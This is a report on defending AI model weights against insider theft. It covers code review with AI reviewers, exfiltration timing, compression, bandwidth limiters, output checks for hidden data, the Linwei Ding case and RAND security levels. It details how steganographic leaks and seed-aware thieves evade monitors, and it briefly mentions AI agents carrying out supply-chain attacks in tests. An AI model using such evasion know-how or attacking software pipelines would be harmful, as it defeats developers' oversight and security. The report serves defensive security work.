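The main problem may be a few people producing more AI-written code than their colleagues can review, rather than the use of AI itself. A developer could limit how many changes each person can submit to the software that handles weights, or count how many each reviewer approves in a day.

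*On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that open-source projects close most AI-assisted changes without any explicit review. It also finds that projects approve these changes faster and with less scrutiny when they come from contributors who don't own the code than when they come from core members, which is the reverse of the pattern for human-only work. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that humans went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. These findings are compatible if many changes get no review and the rest get a fairly thorough one.

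### One person with two AI agents

At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI review spread from about 19% of changes to 84% as human review fell. These figures don't show how many deliberate attacks the AI reviewers would catch.

Developers elsewhere also use AI in code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which only 1% of respondents had no experience of this. About 79% used AI to understand changes or guide their review, between 13% and 23% let it produce comments autonomously, and a quarter used it to decide which parts of a change to focus on. This last use could matter a lot for security, because if the AI classifies harmful lines as routine, the reviewer may never look at them, even though the record will show that a human approved the change.

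If an engineer tells one AI agent to write a change and another to review it, the repository may show two accounts, but only one person has made any decisions. A thief therefore doesn't need to deceive or recruit anyone else. The same is true if the engineer approves a change their own agent wrote. Requiring two humans, as SLSA does, therefore helps only if the company treats the person who instructed the agent as the author.

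| Who wrote the change | Who approves it | What a dishonest engineer has to overcome |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer | A colleague | One other person |
| An AI agent the engineer directs | The same engineer | Nothing |
| An AI agent the engineer directs | An AI reviewer the engineer also directs | Nothing |
| An AI agent the engineer directs | An AI reviewer that a separate team runs | A program the engineer can't reconfigure |
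| An AI agent the engineer directs | A colleague | One other person |

In the fourth arrangement, an AI reviewer with instructions that the engineer can't change can read every line of every change, which tired humans don't do. But it works more like an automated test than a colleague, because it has no career to lose and no memory of the engineer behaving oddly outside the review. If the author and the reviewer are copies of the same model, they may also share blind spots, which would make the second review less useful than it seems. For code that can read the weights, an AI reviewer should supplement a human one.

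AI agents have carried out supply-chain attacks in tests, so a developer that trusts its engineers still has reason to check the code their agents write.

### The case for review as a deterrent

Defenders of two-party review can accept most of this and still support the rule. A thief doesn't know which reviewer will be paying attention. An employee with a 30% chance of being caught would be risking their job and probably a criminal case, and many people wouldn't take that risk. Without the rule, the employee could make the change without anyone else looking at it.

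How much code review deters a malicious engineer depends on what happens after reviewers catch a harmful change. Suppose they catch such changes 65% of the time. If being caught once ends the engineer's career, the engineer succeeds 35% of the time. If colleagues treat each caught change as an honest mistake, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.65⁵, or about 88%. An engineer can easily explain away a missing check, but not code that sends the weights to an outside address. An AI developer should therefore keep a record of rejected changes to its most sensitive code and have someone outside the team look for patterns.

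Review also leaves evidence, because it ties each change to an author and an approver. After the Minnesota episode, kernel developers used the project's history to find the university's past contributions and check them again. They could not have done this without the records, and it still took a lot of work. A commenter on LWN counted 85 developers whom the board thanked for it.

Deterrence works less well on someone who doesn't expect to face the consequences. Jia Tan was using a false name and could abandon it. An engineer who plans to leave the country, or who is acting under threat from a foreign government, may not care about losing a job. An outsider with a stolen account leaves somebody else's name in the log. Nobody can count the thefts that review has prevented, so we can only estimate how strong the deterrent is. It's probably substantial for ordinary employees and weak for agents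 of a state.

### An experiment that would measure the detection rate

An AI developer could measure *D* directly by planting harmful-looking changes in its own review queue. Its security team would write the changes to get past review and submit them through the accounts of engineers who had agreed to help. The signing service would keep a secret list of these changes and refuse to sign anything that contained one, so any that reviewers missed could never reach a host with real weights.

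A hundred planted changes would measure the detection rate to within about 10 percentage points. The company that He and colleagues studied handled roughly 84,000 changes a year, so a hundred would be about one in 840, rare enough that reviewers wouldn't start expecting them. The developer could also randomly assign some changes to reviewers with a security reminder, an AI assistant or a second human colleague. Comparing these groups would take more planted changes. For example, each group would need about 135 to reliably distinguish a detection rate of 65% from one of 80%.

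A developer can get consent from its own reviewers more easily than the Minnesota researchers could from Linux volunteers. One LWN commenter compared the Minnesota study to the fake phishing emails that many employers send their staff, and another replied that senior managers approve those exercises and employees agree to them in their terms of work. A developer could tell reviewers once, in advance, that tests will happen at some point, and promise not to punish anyone who misses a planted change. It should also publish how many changes it planted and how many its reviewers caught, since a report of successes without the total would be no more useful than the five Linux patches.

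The experiment would measure *r* and *n* together, and records of how long reviewers spent on each change would help separate them. It couldn't measure *a*, because a reviewer who would help a real thief still has good reason to reject a stranger's malicious change.

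## Whether detection comes in time, and what limits on outgoing data add

If reviewers miss some harmful changes, an altered release will occasionally run on hosts that hold model weights. Someone may discover it hours or months later. How much the discovery helps depends mostly on whether the thief has already finished copying the weights.

An operator who secretly reads users' messages needs the altered software to keep running, because users write new messages every day. An auditor who finds the software after a month can't undo the reading that has already happened, but can protect everything users write afterwards. A weight thief needs the software only until one copy is complete. The copy then works indefinitely on the thief's own machines and the developer can't recall it, so removing the altered software at that point protects only future models.

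### Which controls act before a release runs

Most of the controls can either stop a release or merely reveal it later. Usually the difference is whether anything waits for their result.

| Control | Stops a release if | Only reveals it later if |
|---|---|---|
| Two-party review | The reviewer notices the harmful code | Investigators reread the change after a theft |
| Provenance | The signing service demands it before signing | Investigators use it to trace a bad release |
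| Deployment check | The scheduler refuses the job | Someone uses the emergency override, and staff read the alert afterwards |
| Independent rebuilding | Hosts wait for enough matching hashes | Someone compares the hashes after release |
| Transparency log | The key service refuses unlisted software | An auditor finds harmful code in a listed release |

A developer can turn late warnings into refusals by making hosts or the key service wait, but this delay doesn't help with harmful code that two people have approved.

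### How long a copy takes

The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, occupy 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 × 10¹² bits. At 10 gigabits per second, a common speed for a server's network connection, sending the weights takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At 1 megabit per second, it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

The next table assumes that the transfer starts just after a check, so the thief has the whole interval until the next one.

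| Sending rate | Time for the full copy | Sent by a daily check | Sent by a weekly audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | Everything | Everything |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | Everything | Everything |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 11% | 76% |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 1.1% | 7.6% |

At the fastest transfer rate, a daily check at a random time has less than a 1% chance of happening during the transfer, and someone would then have only minutes to act. At the slowest rate, even a weekly audit leaves plenty of time to act, provided it can detect the problem. Google's daily re-check of running jobs would miss it, because the re-check flags jobs that break the policy, and an approved release complies with the policy.

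Staged rollout, in which an operator tries a release on a few hosts before installing it everywhere, is less effective at preventing weight theft than at limiting ordinary faults. A release that crashes does damage in proportion to the number of hosts running it, but a thief needs only the first 1% of hosts because they already hold complete copies of the model.

A staged rollout becomes more useful if each host can send only a limited amount of data. Suppose 1,000 hosts serve a model with about 1 terabyte of weights, and each can send 1 megabit per second. An altered release running on all of them could send a different thousandth of the weights from each host and finish in 2.2 hours. If the first stage has only ten hosts, the same theft would take 9.3 days, and 11% of the weights would be stolen after a day of observation. The developer should also limit the total amount the fleet can send,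 or the protection disappears when the rollout finishes.

### What late detection is still worth

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes thefts that finish before anyone can respond, thefts that take days or weeks, and leaks so slow that the model may have lost its value by the time they finish. Detection is clearly useful in the second case, and a monthly audit might be enough in the third.

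Detection may also deter people, as code review does. Rinberg and colleagues compare random checks to a prison where one guard can look into any cell and the prisoners never know when he is looking. They add the condition that the thief can't take everything in a single action. A 13-minute transfer comes close to being a single action.

After a fast theft, investigators can still find the culprit and close the route before the next model arrives. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tests a watermark that could help them. The watermark hides a 128-bit message in one layer of the weights, recording when and where that copy existed. Adding it took a tenth of a second on one GPU, and the researchers could still read the whole message after the model was trained further. They didn't test whether a thief could remove it deliberately.

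None of this gets the weights back, and the deterrent is weak against state agents. To get more from detection, a developer has to slow the transfer down.

### Compression and partial theft

A thief doesn't need a perfect copy. Brown and colleagues compressed models much further than companies do when serving them, accepting that the thief would have to retrain the result before using it. Their main result is 16-fold compression, measured from 16 bits per weight. Measured from one byte per weight, it is about 7-fold.

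| Bits kept per weight | Time at 10 gigabits per second | Time at 1 megabit per second | How well the copy worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13 minutes | 93 days | Original |
| 1.52 | 2.5 minutes | 18 days | A 7-billion-parameter model fell from 70.5% to 48.5% on a broad knowledge test |
| 1.15 | 1.9 minutes | 13 days | A 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 56.5% to 54.9% on the same test |
| 0.1 | 10 seconds | 28 hours | Brown and colleagues didn't test the compressed model on tasks |

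The times are for the one-trillion-parameter example, while the test results come from much smaller models. The 7-billion-parameter model was retrained far less than the smaller one, so a thief with more computing power might recover more of its ability. The last row is based on a 70-billion-parameter model whose weights barely changed numerically when compressed. That result would be a serious problem if it were confirmed, but for now it's safer to plan around a 7-fold reduction.

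Compression also lets a thief take more of the model before being stopped. After a week at 1 megabit per second, a thief would have 7.6% of the original file but more than half of the 1.15-bit version. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. That is probably right for a copy missing half its layers, though a thief might be able to retrain some of what is missing.

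Developers can't do much to make weights harder to compress. When Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, the cost of compressing it rose by only 3–10%.

### Limiting data outside the host

Some security engineers assume that malicious software will eventually run next to the weights, whatever protections the pipeline has. They conclude that something other than the host must limit how much data can leave. A device on the network path counts outgoing bits and holds back anything over a set rate. Incoming data, such as users' prompts, can still arrive at full speed.

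The limiter gives every release the same bandwidth, so it restricts a harmful release even if nobody detects it. This makes it one of the few controls that restrict two insiders who collude to approve such a release.

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit at the boundary of each enclave that holds weights, so that it works even if nobody detects the attempt. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests using a cable that physically can't carry data fast enough to send the model quickly. Its author, who wrote that he isn't a security expert, gave upload limits about a 25% chance of fairly cheaply forcing thieves to break in physically, and about a 60% chance of at least being a useful line of defence.

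Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company has limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Anthropic called these limits "preliminary" and more experimental than its other measures. It expected eventually to set them low enough that even a thief who had compromised much of its systems would struggle to finish taking the weights before being detected. An early benefit was that staff had to find out what data was leaving and why.

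Anthropic didn't publish the rate at which data can leave, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. The security standard it was meeting also doesn't cover theft by insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. The limits may well slow such an insider down, but Anthropic didn't claim they would stop one.

### The traffic that has to leave

A developer that serves a model to the public can't simply limit outgoing data to 1 megabit per second. Rinberg and colleagues use the example of a 1 TB model whose servers send out about 1 TB of text a day, an average of 93 megabits per second. A limit of 1 megabit per second would block 99% of this text, but a limit high enough to let it all through would also let an attacker send out the whole model in a day.

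Redwood Research proposes shrinking the legitimate traffic. The developer puts copies of a weaker model, whose theft it could accept, both inside and outside the secure area. The weaker model predicts what the strong model will write, and the secure area sends only the information needed to correct the prediction. Hidden reasoning and discarded drafts can stay inside.

Its example is a future model of 10¹⁴ bytes that writes a short book for each of 8 billion people, a total of 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens (the words and word fragments that language models produce). At 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up a tenth as much data as the model. But Redwood Research's small experiment only achieved somewhat below 1 bit per token. At 1 bit, the books would take up as much data as the model, and a thief who controlled all the outgoing traffic could take the whole model.

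A thief can rarely control all of it, since customers would notice if their answers turned into gibberish. The thief would have to hide data inside answers that still read normally and collect them through ordinary accounts. Brown and colleagues estimate the time this takes as

*T* = (*M* × *c*) / (*E* × *N* × *s*),

where *M* is the model's size in bits, *c* the fraction left after compression, *E* the output per account per day, *N* the number of accounts the thief controls, and *s* the share of the output that can carry hidden data. They consider a model of 1.8 trillion 16-bit parameters, 200,000 accounts receiving ten pages of text a day, and *s* = 0.1. Without compression the theft takes 6,000 days. With their assumed 32-fold compression it takes 188.

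The estimate also assumes a 0.1% chance of detection each day. The thief then succeeds with probability 0.999^*T*, where *T* is the length of the theft in days. This is 0.2% without compression and 83% with it. If each account also receives one image a day, the compressed theft takes less than four days. A developer could therefore put its image and voice generators on separate machines, so that hosts holding the main model's weights send out only text. The estimate leaves out any extra risk of detection from sending more data each day, so it probably overstates the chance that the fastest thefts succeed.

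### Checking answers for hidden data

A language model picks each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the developer records the seed, a trusted server can work out which token the model should have picked. A compromised host that chooses different tokens to carry hidden data will produce mismatches.

The trusted server can check a whole answer in one pass, which takes much less computing than generating it, and it needs to check only a random sample. If 1% of messages carry hidden data, a random sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

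Honest hosts produce mismatches too, because rounding differs slightly between runs. Rinberg and colleagues therefore define a set of acceptable tokens at each position. If a position has *a* acceptable tokens, a thief who stays within the set can hide at most log₂ *a* bits there, whatever method they use. On a 30-billion-parameter model, this limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of the outgoing information and lengthened a one-day theft to more than 200 days. They report a false-alarm rate below 1% in the abstract but 0.01% in the introduction, a large difference for a company that sends billions of tokens.

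The guarantee holds only if the checking server and the logs are trustworthy. The thief must also be unable to predict which answers the server will check, influence the seeds, or signal in some other way, such as through the timing of replies.

Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine evidence from many answers. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested a rule that raises an alarm at the first token the earlier method classes as dangerous. Nearly every honest sequence of 250 answers set off the alarm, yet the rule missed every attack by a thief who didn't know the seed.

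Their own test keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each answer it multiplies the score by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*),

where *A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ is a weight set before the answer arrives. On honest traffic the score doesn't grow on average, so it has at most a 1-in-200 chance of ever reaching 200, where the alarm sounds. (The full test averages seven such scores, each for a different size of mismatch.) Allowing another 0.5% for a bad estimate of *q*, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the test runs. This holds only while the prompts and serving software resemble those used to set *q*.

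| Thief | Model | Hidden bits per token | Caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know the seed | All four tested | 0.10–0.18 | 100% |
| Knows the seed | Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100% |
| Knows the seed | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.018 | 46% |
| Knows the seed | OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 2% |
| Knows the seed | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

The two models in the last rows are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their weights for each token. They produced more mismatches in honest use, which made theft harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to show that the design caused the extra mismatches.

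The undetected leaks are slow. If a developer sends out 1 TB of text a day at four bytes per token, and a thief hides 0.03 bits in each token and collects every token, stealing the 1 TB model takes almost three years. If the model is compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, it takes about five months.

At the same rate, however, a 256-bit key fits into about 8,400 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each. If that key decrypts the weights and the thief already has the encrypted file, neither the bandwidth limit nor the output check protects the weights. The developer therefore has to limit data leaving both the hosts and the storage that holds encrypted weights and backups.

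### Who controls the limiter

A network limiter usually runs firmware that someone signs and updates. If the pipeline that delivers the altered release can also update the limiter, the same insider might raise the limit first. This is a good objection to a limit that is just a setting on the host or on a switch that the host's administrators manage.

It is weaker against a separate device, because limiting traffic is a much simpler job than serving a model. The serving software may change every day, while a limiter might go a year without an update. The limiter's owner can therefore gather several custodians for each change and have experts read all of the code.

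| What the developer separates | Who can no longer lift the limit alone | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Someone who runs the hosts or the build pipeline | A manager with authority over both teams |
| Signing keys | A custodian of the keys for host software | The limiter's own custodians |
| Suppliers | A manufacturer whose firmware runs on the hosts | Parts that both suppliers buy from the same company |

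As with key custodians and rebuilders, a shared weakness removes much of the benefit. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting an altered release onto the hosts and an independent 2% chance of taking over the limiter, the chance of both is 0.2%. A 1% chance of stealing one administrator account that controls both raises that to about 1.2%. Separate administrators are therefore probably the first thing to pay for, and they cost less than custom hardware.

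Redwood Research would also split the light in the outgoing fibre-optic cable and send it to several monitors, some of them built through an unusual manufacturing process to avoid shared backdoors. The monitors would have no internet connection, only a screen for staff to read. An insider who had altered the limiter would have to evade the monitors too, although they wouldn't block any data. Rinberg and colleagues suggest something similar for checking outputs, with several trusted servers run by independent teams.

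Developers also have legitimate reasons to exceed the limit on outgoing data, such as copying a new model to another data centre. If staff can lift the limit temporarily, a thief will look for a way to get it lifted. Thiergart and colleagues would keep the limit in place and move anything larger on encrypted physical media, which is slow and inconvenient but removes the reason to lift the limit.

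## What is known about insider theft and AI developers' defences

An engineer who is already allowed to read a company's secrets can steal them without tampering with its software. In one case that US prosecutors have documented in detail, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, used his authorised access to copy confidential documents about the company's AI supercomputers.

### The Linwei Ding case

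Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helped GPUs run efficiently in its data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), he first uploaded material to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022, and that series of uploads ended on 2 May 2023. He copied material into a notes program on his work laptop, saved it as PDF files and uploaded them from Google's network.

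The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists what Linwei Ding took: details of Google's TPU chips, its GPU systems, a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The list doesn't include model weights. The original indictment cited more than 500 files. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that a later indictment raised this to more than 1,000, and that prosecutors showed the jury evidence of more than 2,000 stolen pages.

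Google had ordinary defences against insiders, and Ding got past them without any advanced hacking.

| Google's control | What happened |
|---|---|
| Only staff whose work required the documents could read them | Ding's work required them |
| Staff needed two-factor login and a recognised device | He used his own account and work laptop |
| Software monitored and logged certain data transfers | Google didn't act on his uploads until December 2023 |
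| Staff scanned a badge to enter the building | A colleague scanned his while he was in China |

On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the earlier uploads. According to the prosecution's evidence, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so after he signed the statement.

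On about 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as a start-up's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It locked his laptop and searched his network history, and only then discovered the earlier uploads, more than 19 months after the first one and three weeks after he signed the statement. A full search of his history on 8 December would probably have exposed him before he made the final copy.

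In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that a judge threw out part of the conviction in August. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* says the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended at the time that he would benefit the Chinese government.

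On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding, a former Google engineer, to a day less than a year in prison. He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing. In October the US imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

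The sentence was short compared with the maximum of ten years for each trade-secret count, although the judge exceeded the standard range of zero to six months. It may not deter someone who values the money they expect from selling a model far more than a year of freedom.

None of the controls on signed software would have stopped Ding, because he didn't change any software. A cap on outgoing data wouldn't have helped much either, because 2,000 pages of plain text are only about 6 megabytes, which a 1-megabit-per-second connection can send in under a minute.

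### The absence of a known case

No public case appears to involve an employee of an AI developer using a malicious signed release to steal model weights. The SolarWinds intruders put a backdoor into signed updates, and Jia Tan put one into XZ Utils from a position of trust, but neither was trying to steal model weights.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, counts at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral. It doesn't attribute either to altered software. The insiders it lists include Hanjuan Jin, a Motorola software engineer who went to prison for stealing trade secrets. The report is based partly on interviews with 32 experts, who generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

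The lack of a known case is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Suppose each theft through a signed release has a 10% chance of becoming public. If three such thefts had happened, the chance that none had become public would be 0.9³, or about 73%. With ten thefts, it would still be about 35%.

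Insiders may never have stolen weights through signed host software or the build pipeline. Few companies have had weights worth this much effort, and only for a few years. An insider with an easier route would have no reason to use this one. Cases that become public probably overrepresent careless thieves, since Google might never have searched Ding's history if he hadn't looked for investors at a public event.

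### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers that a system should withstand, and each level includes the requirements of those below it. The table lists their requirements for staff and software.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Insiders and code review | Software supply chain and code near the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Limit access to relevant staff and log it | Check the reputation of important software |
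| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Log all sensitive actions | Review suppliers' security |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Two people approve sensitive code | Compare running software with a protected master copy |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Wait at least 24 hours before accepting a change | Allow only listed software, all of it at SLSA Level 3 |
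| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works on the system alone | Use software built in-house or by an extremely reliable source |

The step from SL2 to SL3 is the most important one for insider theft. RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model for SL2, though it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. For SL3, it specifies that "Updates to sensitive code need to be approved by at least two people" and that engineers must have no way around this, such as a forced submission or direct access to the files.

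Under SL3, any code with access to the weights should also use as little outside code as possible. The master copy, which RAND calls a "gold image", helps reveal software that someone changed after approval, but not a harmful release that became the new master copy through the normal process.

The 24-hour wait at SL4 is one of the few requirements that could hinder a colluding pair. RAND is concerned about an attacker who controls several employees' devices and uses them overnight to propose and approve a change. The delay gives other people time to see the change and block it. It would also work against two dishonest engineers if a third person looks at the change and understands it.

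SL4 also calls for confidential computing, in which a protected environment will "only run prespecified and audited signed code". That code must not output the weights or their encryption key. RAND warns that popular machine-learning platforms probably wouldn't pass a strict review for the list of allowed software, because they depend on many other packages. A developer would have to do a great deal of work to secure one, or build its own.

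RAND describes SLSA as "far from a guarantee" because, at the time, it didn't cover malicious suppliers or tampering with source code. RAND tells developers to verify every dependency separately.

A few of RAND's measures would protect the weights even if a harmful release had every approval. At SL4, hardware such as low-bandwidth cables limits the data that can leave the systems storing the weights to perhaps 5% of the weights' size per year. At SL5, one of the two storage options is a device like a hardware security module that holds a whole model and can run and fine-tune it but can't output its weights. This restriction would be enforced by the device's hardware and "not only through the validation of signed code". An insider who could ship any release would then still have no command that returned the weights, though the device would also have to restrict fine-tuning so that nobody could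 work out the weights from the results.

RAND knew of no such device in 2024 and wrote that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." The other storage option, a completely isolated network, is easier to imagine but doesn't suit a model that serves the public.

RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. A harmful change that two people have approved passes signing, provenance checks, rebuilding and a transparency log, so none of these counts as a layer against a colluding pair, though a developer could easily count them as four. The developer would need a different kind of defence, such as a separate limit on outgoing data.

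RAND presents the levels as a rough guide, "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and disagreed more about each higher level. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

### Later work

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's final report of July 2026 (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), applies the same approach to research ideas. It defines five levels for protecting methods and design know-how, which someone can pass on in a short conversation. From the third level, it requires insider-risk controls and supply-chain checks. The main remedy it proposes is to divide up knowledge so that fewer people hold all of it. Ding's documents about chips and software resemble design know-how more than they resemble weights.

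RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* gives more basic advice, which is to encrypt the weights of deployed models, keep them on secure servers and restrict access by role. These measures are sensible, but they don't stop an insider who can alter the serving software.

The SL5 Task Force, a group of around 40 people from across the industry, wants US laboratories to be able to adopt SL5. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), one of its two leaders, gave a three-year timeline for this, starting in May 2025. The 2026 SL5 standard, which she co-wrote, is still a preliminary draft, so no developer can yet claim to meet a final version.

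Thiergart and RAND's 2026 report differ on how far to restrict staff. Thiergart argues that dividing up information as strictly as US government programmes do would reduce laboratories' productivity too much, and that government security clearances take too long. In the RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make such divisions their central principle, but they accept that the higher levels would substantially restrict ordinary research. If Thiergart is right, developers will have to rely more on technical controls that work even if staff can't be fully trusted.

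### What developers have disclosed

In 2024 RAND noted that companies' published safety frameworks, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, did not yet include concrete plans for security measures. Some developers have since described particular systems in more detail. The table separates promises, working systems and outside checks because they are different kinds of evidence.

| Developer and system | Stated commitment | Described implementation | Outside verification |
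|---|---|---|---|
| Google, production services | No single person should be able to change production code | Binary Authorization for Borg checks most production workloads before they run | SLSA uses it as a case study, which isn't an audit |
| Google, Private AI Compute | Keep users' data private | Google checks the software, attests the servers and disables shell access | NCC Group reviewed the design and concluded that no single insider could defeat it |
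| Anthropic, systems holding weights | Make it hard for a thief to finish copying the weights unnoticed | Preliminary limits on outgoing data | Outsiders can't calculate the protection, because Anthropic hasn't published the rate |
| Anthropic and Pattern Labs, confidential inference | Decrypt weights only for approved software | A reference design | Pattern Labs co-wrote the design, so it isn't an independent check |
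| Meta, Private Processing | Publish program images for researchers | Users' devices refuse software missing from Cloudflare's ledger | Trail of Bits audited it and found serious weaknesses |

The table leaves out OpenAI and xAI, but their absence isn't evidence that their defences are weaker. RAND accepts that companies can't responsibly reveal everything about their security. That makes outside audits more valuable, because an auditor can confirm that a control works without publishing its details.

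Google has described the strongest combination of two-party control, checks on the build and limits on which software may run. It hasn't described how its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, protects weights during research, so it is unclear whether the same controls apply there.

Meta's ledger works as a public list of allowed software, but it protects WhatsApp users' data rather than model weights. Anthropic's work with Pattern Labs deals most directly with weights. It shows that Anthropic has thought carefully about who can change the list of approved software, but it is a reference design and doesn't establish what runs on Anthropic's own hosts. The security standard that Anthropic adopted in 2025 also doesn't cover threats from insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights.

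The outside reviews of Google's and Meta's systems are evidence that experts can find design flaws before a thief does, but both examined services built to protect users' data. An auditor working on weight theft would need to ask other questions, such as whether two engineers on the serving team could ship a release by themselves.

In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. This was an informal judgement that no company had confirmed, and it is now more than a year old. If she was right, many laboratories were only then adopting SL3, the first level designed to stop insiders, which requires two people to approve sensitive code.

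### Which route to close first

Some security engineers would rank research access above the build pipeline as a route to model weights, and the Ding case supports them. A researcher who can copy the weights doesn't need to get a harmful release past a reviewer, a build platform and a key service. Researchers often need to work with weights directly, and RAND notes that much of the popular software for debugging and interpretability research gives them full access. Thiergart said in 2025 that some weights were still on researchers' own machines and laptops, which wouldn't meet even SL2.

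Suppose an insider has a 30% chance of stealing the weights through research access and an independent 5% chance through a signed release. If they try both, they succeed about 34% of the time. Cutting the release route to 1% lowers that only to 31%, while cutting the research route to 5% lowers it to about 10%. These numbers are invented, but any developer with one very weak route would get a similar result. RAND similarly warns that extra spending on one kind of attack doesn't make up for gaps elsewhere.

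The main argument for starting to secure the release path now is that the work takes a long time. A developer can revoke a researcher's access in an afternoon, but making a large serving image reproducible could take years. RAND generally advises developers to finish one security level before spending heavily on the next, but it makes an exception for slow measures when a company needs to move up several levels within a few years.

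Controls on releases also protect against sabotage. Thiergart expects rival states to have stronger reasons to sabotage each other's models as AI takes over more AI research. Someone who can alter the serving software could damage a model's work as well as copy its weights. She also wants laboratories to treat AI models as a new kind of insider threat, and models that write code are already part of the build pipeline.

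Restricting researchers' access to the weights makes the software release path more important. At SL3, RAND wants staff to reach the weights only through restricted software, with limited exceptions. It would let at most 100 people run their own code with limits on the output, 50 work with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. The restricted software can still read the weights, so anyone who can change it gains much of the access that researchers lost. RAND therefore classes any edit to that software as a sensitive action that needs two people's approval.

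A developer could reasonably start by removing weights from laptops, cutting the number of people who can copy them, and requiring two-person approval for the few programs that can read them. None of these measures needs new technology. Independent rebuilding and public logs can follow, but the engineering work for them would start early. A developer that has already closed off research access should secure the release path first, because its remaining insiders have few other ways to reach the weights.
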